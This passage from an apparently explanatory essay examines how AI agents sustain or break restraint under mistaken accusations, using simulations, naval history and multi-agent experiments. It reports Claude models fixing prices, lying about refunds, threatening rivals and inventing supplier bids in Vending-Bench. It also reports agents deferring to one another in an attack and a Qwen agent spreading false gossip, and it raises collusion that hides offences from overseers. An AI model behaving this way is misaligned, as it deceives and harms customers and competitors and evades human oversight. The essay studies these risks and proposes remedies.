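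Shared errors are also worse than independent ones for players using tit for tat. If both defect by mistake in the same round, they each get 1 point a round until the next error, compared with an average of 2.5 when only one errs. Over the long run, players whose errors always coincide spend half their time in mutual cooperation and half in mutual defection, so they average (3 + 1)/2 = 2 points a round, compared with 2.25 when errors are independent. Players using win-stay, lose-shift return to cooperation in the round after a shared error.

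The risk of mistaken retaliation grows when many companies rely on the same model. If that model tends to mistake a network failure for an attack, all their agents may retaliate at once. Anderson warns of such "sudden turns" by large groups of agents and argues that any AI system monitoring them should run on a different model, ideally from a different family. Anthropic expects real-world agents to vary more than those in its experiments, since they will have different histories and will not all be Claude models.

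### Training agents to resist exploitation

To reciprocate, an agent has to notice when a rival is cheating and respond. Anthropic trained Claude Opus 4.7 in business skills and in resisting adversarial agents. The company later found that this training had inadvertently contributed to dishonesty and other misconduct, so it left it out of Opus 4.8.

The misconduct appeared in Vending-Bench, a simulation by Andon Labs in which an agent runs a vending machine business for a year, starting with $500. In a version called Vending-Bench Arena, several agents compete for customers and can message each other. Opus 4.7 and two other Claude models formed price cartels, lied about paying refunds and used their control of supplies to dictate a competitor's prices. Anderson adds that Claude threatened its rivals.

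Andon Labs found no deception or power-seeking by Opus 4.8. However, the model still fixed prices, though less often than earlier models, and frequently threatened price wars, so Anderson goes too far in writing that the cartels and threats disappeared along with the training. Opus 4.8 offered one competitor mutual restraint at customers' expense: "Please restore your benchmark prices and I'll keep holding mine right there."

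Without the training, Opus 4.8 was also easier to cheat. It sent about thirty times as much money to fraudulent suppliers as Opus 4.7 did, and it accepted prices about twice as high from other suppliers. Anthropic reports the final balances for the version without competitors.

| Reasoning effort | Opus 4.7 | Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | $10,937 | $2,992 |
| High | $7,971 | $5,787 |

The comparison can't isolate the effect of the business training, because the two models may differ in other ways. Opus 4.8 earned almost twice as much when it reasoned less, so its memory problems probably explain part of the gap. A better test would compare versions of the same model with and without the business training, but Anthropic does not report one.

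The improvement in conduct did not last. According to Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026), the later model Claude Fable 5 formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs of other business simulations, compared with 4 of 12 for Opus 4.8. A difference this large would arise by chance about one time in ten with so few runs. But in five runs of the Arena, Fable 5 was the only model to propose price-fixing. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 5 later set a record on Vending-Bench while inventing supplier bids and breaking truces.

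An agent can succeed without behaving this way. In those five Arena runs, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 never agreed to fix prices and still finished ahead of Fable 5. All these results come from simulations, and the Claude models often realised this, which may have made them more willing to break rules. When Opus 4.8 refused to act unethically, it seemed to do so to avoid punishment, whereas the older Claude Sonnet 4.5 had appealed to ethics. A model that holds back to avoid punishment may stop holding back when it doesn't expect to be caught.

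Developers also train agents to cooperate, which carries a different risk. Epoch AI's *Why future AI agents will be trained to work together* (2025) predicted that companies would train copies of a model to coordinate on large tasks. According to Anderson, OpenAI believes such training helped make its agents defer to one another during the attack on Hugging Face. Learning to work together on a task does not by itself teach copies to avoid harming a competitor's agents.

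## What would let restraint survive a false accusation?

A remedy for false accusations has to protect an innocent rival without letting a real offender easily escape punishment. Generous strategies leave some real attacks unpunished, and contrite ones work only if both sides agree about what happened. Other remedies add more time, better information, money or a third party.

### Waiting, and hitting back less

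The simplest remedy is to wait for more evidence. Suppose an alarm sounds after 90% of real attacks and in 10% of peaceful rounds. The victim can retaliate in the next round or wait one more round for a second, independent check that is equally reliable. An attack still gains 2 points, and the discount factor is 0.9.

| | Act on the first alarm | Wait for both checks |
|---|---|---|
| Real attacks punished | 90% | 81% |
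| Peaceful rounds that lead to punishment | 10% | 1% |
| Penalty needed to deter an attack | 2.5 points | 3.0 points |
| Average loss to an innocent rival per round | 0.25 points | 0.03 points |

Waiting for a second check spares an innocent rival nearly nine tenths of its losses, but the penalty has to rise by about a quarter. This works only if the second check is independent. If a forger can plant both pieces of evidence, the victim will blame the wrong rival later but just as confidently.

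A victim can also defend itself while it waits. Hugging Face shut out its intruders a week before it learned whose agents they were. Replacing a stolen password doesn't harm an innocent suspect, and it reduces what a cheat can gain from the delay.

Weaker retaliation also limits the damage. Suppose each side answers an attack with one that does only a fraction r of the harm. If V wrongly strikes X, each reply is weaker than the strike before it, and the feud dies out. But a deliberate offender now loses only 3r points for a gain of 2, so deterrence requires r ≥ 2/(3δ), or at least 0.74 when δ is 0.9. At that level, all the strikes in a mistaken feud add up to almost three times the harm of the original attack. If each side also overshot by 38%, as people did when pressing each other's fingers in the experiment by Shergill and colleagues, an intended 0.74 would become 1.02 and the feud would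 slowly grow.

The modern law of war restricts whom a state may target in response to a violation. Early codes allowed reprisals under certain conditions, but the Geneva Conventions now prohibit them against prisoners and civilians. In the Lieber Institute's *Reciprocity Without Retaliation* (2026), the political scientist Bryan Peeler argues that states still expect their restraint to earn them legitimacy, reputation and better treatment later. Such a ban protects prisoners even when their government is falsely accused. But it also removes a punishment that might have deterred cheating, and Morrow found few states that kept to the rules while their enemy seriously broke them.

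### A direct channel: the Incidents at Sea Agreement

A rival that says it caused harm by accident can be hard to believe, because a cheat could say the same thing. The American and Soviet navies faced this problem in the 1960s, when their ships and aircraft harassed each other with close passes, mock attacks and deliberate bumping. A captain who mistook a mock attack for a real one could have started a battle. In May 1968, a Soviet bomber crashed into the Norwegian Sea while making passes over the carrier USS *Essex*, killing its whole crew (Pedrozo, 2012, *The U.S.-China Incidents at Sea Agreement*).

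The two countries signed the Incidents at Sea Agreement in May 1972. It bans simulated attacks and requires ships on surveillance to keep a safe distance, according to the Federation of American Scientists. Each side normally gives three to five days' notice of anything that might endanger ships or aircraft. They share information about incidents through the naval attachés in the two capitals, and delegations meet every year to review what has happened. In the first year, the navies also created signals to help captains understand each other's intentions, according to a U.S. Naval Institute article.

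Banning mock attacks removed the behaviour most easily mistaken for a real attack, while notices and signals let a captain explain a manoeuvre before the other captain had to guess. The annual review also made it harder to keep using the same excuse. Suppose an honest navy makes a dangerous mistake in 5% of encounters. Its chance of making five or more in twenty encounters is about one in 400, so a fifth "accident" is hard to believe, though a cheat could still pass off one or two deliberate ones.

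The agreement seems to have worked. Pedrozo, citing another author, reports that incidents fell from 100 to 40 a year within two years. In the 1973 Arab–Israeli war, nearly 150 American and Soviet warships gathered in the eastern Mediterranean without a serious incident between them.

Complaints that led to a change in behaviour are more direct evidence. In September 1983 the Soviet Union shot down a Korean airliner, and its navy then interfered with American and Japanese recovery operations. An American admiral quoted in *Trust Began with a Lie* (Winkler, 2016) said the harassment stopped after the United States protested through the channel. The channel also changed American behaviour. Navy Secretary John Lehman said in 1983 that the United States had altered how its aircraft approached Soviet bombers after the Soviets raised concerns (Winkler, 2022, *We Are Not Hearing About Any Fiftieth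 Anniversary IncSea Celebrations*).

The annual US-Soviet review was nearly postponed when the two sides most needed it. In April 1980, months after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, the United States counted eight violations around one of its ships, the *Harlan County*, and the head of the US Navy considered a delay. A Pentagon legal adviser objected that the review was the place to seek redress, and that the Soviets might treat a postponement as a breach. The Americans went to Moscow but declined the usual lavish entertainment.

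None of this isolates the agreement's effect, because relations were already improving when the two sides signed it, and most of the praise comes from American officers. One of them thought the Soviet navy valued the agreement partly for the prestige of dealing directly with the US Navy. Winkler's dissertation, *Cold War at sea*, offers a more useful comparison, finding that the navy-to-navy channel changed the two fleets' behaviour more successfully than ordinary diplomacy did.

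The channel worked less well when the two sides disagreed about the rules. In 1988 two Soviet warships rammed two American ones that were deliberately testing Soviet claims to territorial waters in the Black Sea. The agreement also sets no minimum distances. Moss, writing for the U.S. Naval Institute, asks when a fast, low pass by an attack aircraft becomes a sign of hostile intent, since American captains must defend their ships if they see hostile intent. He suggests fixed distances, which Russia wants and the U.S. Navy has long opposed.

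The agreement is also limited as a model for AI agents, because the navies could usually see whose ship was responsible and only had to work out why it had acted. A direct channel helps an innocent suspect much less, since its denial sounds the same as a guilty one's. Pedrozo adds that a similar agreement with China would not cover the fishing boats and cargo ships that did much of the harassing there. Two companies could likewise agree on rules for their own agents while a contractor's agents ignored them.

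An apology is more convincing when the one apologizing gives something up. At the first annual review in 1973, an airline had failed to deliver the Soviet delegation's luggage. The American admiral falsely told his Soviet counterpart that the Americans hadn't finished searching it, and the Soviet admiral later praised his honesty. An embarrassing admission can evidently win trust even when it is false. Compensation is harder to fake. If an agent gains 2 points by defecting and then gives the victim 3, it ends up worse off than if it had cooperated. An honest agent that made a mistake can offer the same compensation to restore cooperation.

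### Letting each side punish its own

*Explaining Interethnic Cooperation* (Fearon and Laitin, 1996) compares two ways for groups to keep the peace when outsiders can't tell a group's members apart. In the first, the victim's group retaliates against every member of the offender's group. Fear of this can deter offences, but a single accident or false accusation can start a conflict between whole groups. In the second, the victim's group holds back and leaves the offender's group to find and punish the person responsible. The offender's group usually knows its members better, so it is less likely to punish the wrong one. Armies that discipline their own soldiers for killing prisoners work in a similar way.

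An AI company and its agents resemble such a group. Suppose a company runs 100 agents and each harms a rival by mistake in 0.1% of rounds. At least one will do so in about 10% of rounds, so a rival that retaliated against all 100 would be fighting much of the time. The company can check its logs, find the agent responsible and correct the fault. If the logs show that none of its agents was involved, the company can offer them as evidence rather than just deny the accusation.

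But a company can pretend to punish its agents. Deleting one copy costs it almost nothing, because it can start another with the same instructions. The penalty therefore has to fall on the company, for example through compensation or restrictions on what its agents may do. A company that would otherwise face permanent defection loses 2 points in every later round, so it will prefer to pay 3 points now if

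2δ/(1 − δ) ≥ 3, or δ ≥ 0.6.

This threat works on an innocent company too. If it can't prove its innocence, it may pay anyway to avoid a feud, so a rival could profit by inventing attacks. Holding operators responsible therefore protects the innocent only if a third party can check the accusation. Searching a model vendor's logs could help, but not when the vendor is the accused and conducts the search.

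### What a false report does to a reputation

Agents can also warn each other about offenders. *Talk, Judge, Cooperate* (Zhu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tested whether gossip makes self-interested language models cooperate with strangers. In the main game, nine agents met in pairs for 36 rounds, and no pair met twice. One agent in each pair could give up 1 point so that the other received 5. The recipient then posted a public message about the donor in one of five tones, from praise to harsh criticism. Cooperating here meant helping, but the incentives were similar to those for restraint, because an agent that refused to help could expect others to refuse it later.

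The agents believed that the game would continue indefinitely, with a discount factor of 0.99. The table shows how often donors cooperated.

| Model | Without gossip | With gossip |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1, reasoning | 0% | 100% |
| o4-mini | 0% | 98% |
| Kimi-K2 | 0% | 73% |
| Qwen3-235B | 0% | 69% |
| GPT-4o Mini | 36% | 99% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1, chat | 0% | 94% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0% | 94% |
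| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 8% | 60% |

When the agents knew which round was the last, the four models listed first almost never cooperated, even with gossip. They seem to have helped mainly to protect a reputation they expected to need.

Some of the gossip was false. In one game, a Qwen agent received a donation from an agent called Jack, then announced that Jack had refused and advised the others not to help him. Zhu and colleagues also added two agents that never helped anyone but praised each other and falsely criticised the rest. With most models, the regular agents still earned more on average than these two.

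This average doesn't show what happened to an agent like Jack. The researchers say that agents checked gossip against their own experience, but in this game no agent deciding whether to help Jack could have met him before. The deciding agent might have met his accuser and learned to distrust it. An accuser that otherwise behaved well would be much harder to catch, and if it competed with Jack for business, it could ruin him without attacking him.

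False reports also accumulate. Suppose agents help only those who have never refused anyone, one of the strategies Zhu and colleagues use to show that cooperation can last. If 5% of reports about honest donors are false, only 36% of those donors will still have a clean record after 20 donations. The damage can then spread, because an agent that refuses to help Jack has also refused someone, and its own reputation suffers unless others know and accept that it was punishing him.

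Reputation systems therefore need a way to correct mistakes, such as letting old reports expire. Expiry would also help a cheating agent, which could behave badly, wait for the reports to lapse and start again. Zhu and colleagues warn that reputation systems could exclude innocent participants, and they recommend ways to verify what agents report.

### Comparing reputation, mediators and contracts

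*CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared several of these remedies using the same models and games. The researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, a small Qwen model, and Gemini 3 Flash with and without reasoning. They told each model to maximise its own points in four social dilemmas, games where each player gains by defecting but all do better if everyone cooperates.

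| Game | What cooperating means | Each player's payoff if all cooperate | If all defect | Best payoff for a lone defector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | Accepting a cost to help the other | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Traveller's dilemma | Naming the highest price, $5 | 5 | 2 | 6 |
| Trust game | Investing, or sharing the return | 10 | 4 | 20 |
| Public goods game, three players | Paying into a shared fund | 1.5 | 1 | 2 |

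In the traveller's dilemma, two players each name a price. Both receive the lower price, and the player who named it also takes $2 from the other. Each player therefore wants to undercut the other slightly, and this reasoning leads them both down to $2.

When the models played once with no remedy in place, the recent ones almost always defected, whether or not they reasoned first. Only the older GPT-4o cooperated about half the time, and less often in the public goods game. So an operator can't count on restraint in a single encounter from a recent model told to pursue its own payoff.

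The researchers then tested four changes to the rules. Under repetition, the same players met again with probability 0.8 and saw the last three rounds. Under reputation, players changed partners and saw each new partner's recent record. In one version, they also saw the records of that partner's earlier partners. Under mediation, players could let a third party choose their moves by a published rule, such as cooperating only if everyone had handed over control. Under contracts, they could agree on payments that depended on what each player did. The models themselves proposed and voted on the mediators and contracts.

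The next table scales the results so that 0% is the payoff from universal defection and 100% is the payoff from full cooperation. The last column comes from a simulation in which users kept switching to the models that earned more.

| Remedy | Average score | After users switch |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7% | 2% |
| Reputation, including partners' partners | 23% | – |
| Reputation, partner's record only | 32% | – |
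| Repetition | 59% | 99% |
| Mediation | 70% | 100% |
| Contracts | 80% | 100% |

In theory, repetition, mediation, contracts and the fuller version of reputation can all sustain complete cooperation, so the size of these differences surprised the researchers. Reputation did especially badly. The models cooperated less with a partner that had just cooperated than with one with no record, which would give a cheating agent a good reason to change its name. Extra information about partners' partners made the results worse, although an agent needs this information to tell a justified punishment from an unprovoked refusal.

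Each combination of models ran only three times, so the averages are more reliable than the result for any single pairing. Contracts can also raise the total while favouring the models that are better at exploiting them. Without reasoning, Gemini scored 114%, more than it would have earned if everyone had cooperated, while Claude scored 56% and GPT-4o 45%.

CoopEval does not test false accusations, because its software always reported moves correctly. Mediation should work well against them, since a player that has handed its move to the mediator can't have defected in that game. But the mediator controls only the moves players give it, so an agent could still attack through another account.

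Contracts also reduce the damage when a mistake does happen. Suppose a contract makes a proven defector transfer 3 points to its victim. With the payoffs used earlier, defecting against a cooperator now brings 2 points instead of 5, so cooperating is better. If a judge convicts an innocent player, that player loses 3 points once. By comparison, when players err on 1% of moves, each side loses about 25 points in a tit-for-tat feud.

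The payment also rewards false accusations, so the contract should require a deposit that accusers lose if their claim fails. If the judge upholds 40% of false claims, a deposit of 2 points removes the expected profit from lying. A real victim whose claim succeeds 80% of the time would still gain 2 points on average by coming forward. The judge's accuracy matters most, because worse judges require larger deposits, which eventually discourage honest victims too.

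An outside judge can also examine evidence that rivals won't show each other. In the Hugging Face case, OpenAI's records matched the victim's, but two hostile companies might refuse to compare theirs. Each could instead show its logs to a neutral investigator. Tewolde and colleagues note that a reputation system requires all the other players to judge a dispute correctly, whereas with an outside judge, only the judge has to. A cheat may still gain time during the investigation or submit altered logs, and the remedy fails if nobody can make the loser pay.

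### When keeping the peace harms outsiders

The price wars in Green and Porter's cartel are feuds too. A channel that let honest members explain their low prices would prevent these wars, and customers would lose the lower prices they bring. The same problem arises when AI agents are supposed to monitor each other for a human overseer. If the agents forgive offences and settle them privately, the overseer may never hear of them.

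Tewolde and colleagues treat the failure of capable agents to cooperate as the safety problem to solve and mention collusion as a risk that calls for caution, while Duclaux and colleagues worry more about agents covering for each other. The second concern applies more strongly where the agents are competing sellers or are meant to check each other, because the agents gain from their agreement and outsiders are harmed. Rivals in a feud suffer some of the harm themselves, so they have a reason to end it. Preventing feuds matters more where the fighting could spread to systems that other people depend on, as it did when Anthropic's three agents fought over one backend.

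Some remedies are easier to misuse than others. Courts generally won't enforce a price-fixing contract, so a cartel can't openly rely on a judge to punish cheats. But it could use private gossip, mediators run by the agents themselves, or contracts that software enforces automatically, because none of these needs a court's approval.

Secrecy is harder to handle. The American and Soviet navies kept their annual discussions private so that officers could speak freely, but a cartel would want privacy too. A reasonable compromise is to let rival agents report and explain incidents, keep a record that operators and regulators can read, and forbid the agents from discussing prices or ways to avoid oversight. Anthropic's backend agents would have needed little more than this to discover that their instructions conflicted. This compromise would not stop sellers from matching each other's prices on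 a public board, as Anthropic's pricing agents did after they lost every private channel.
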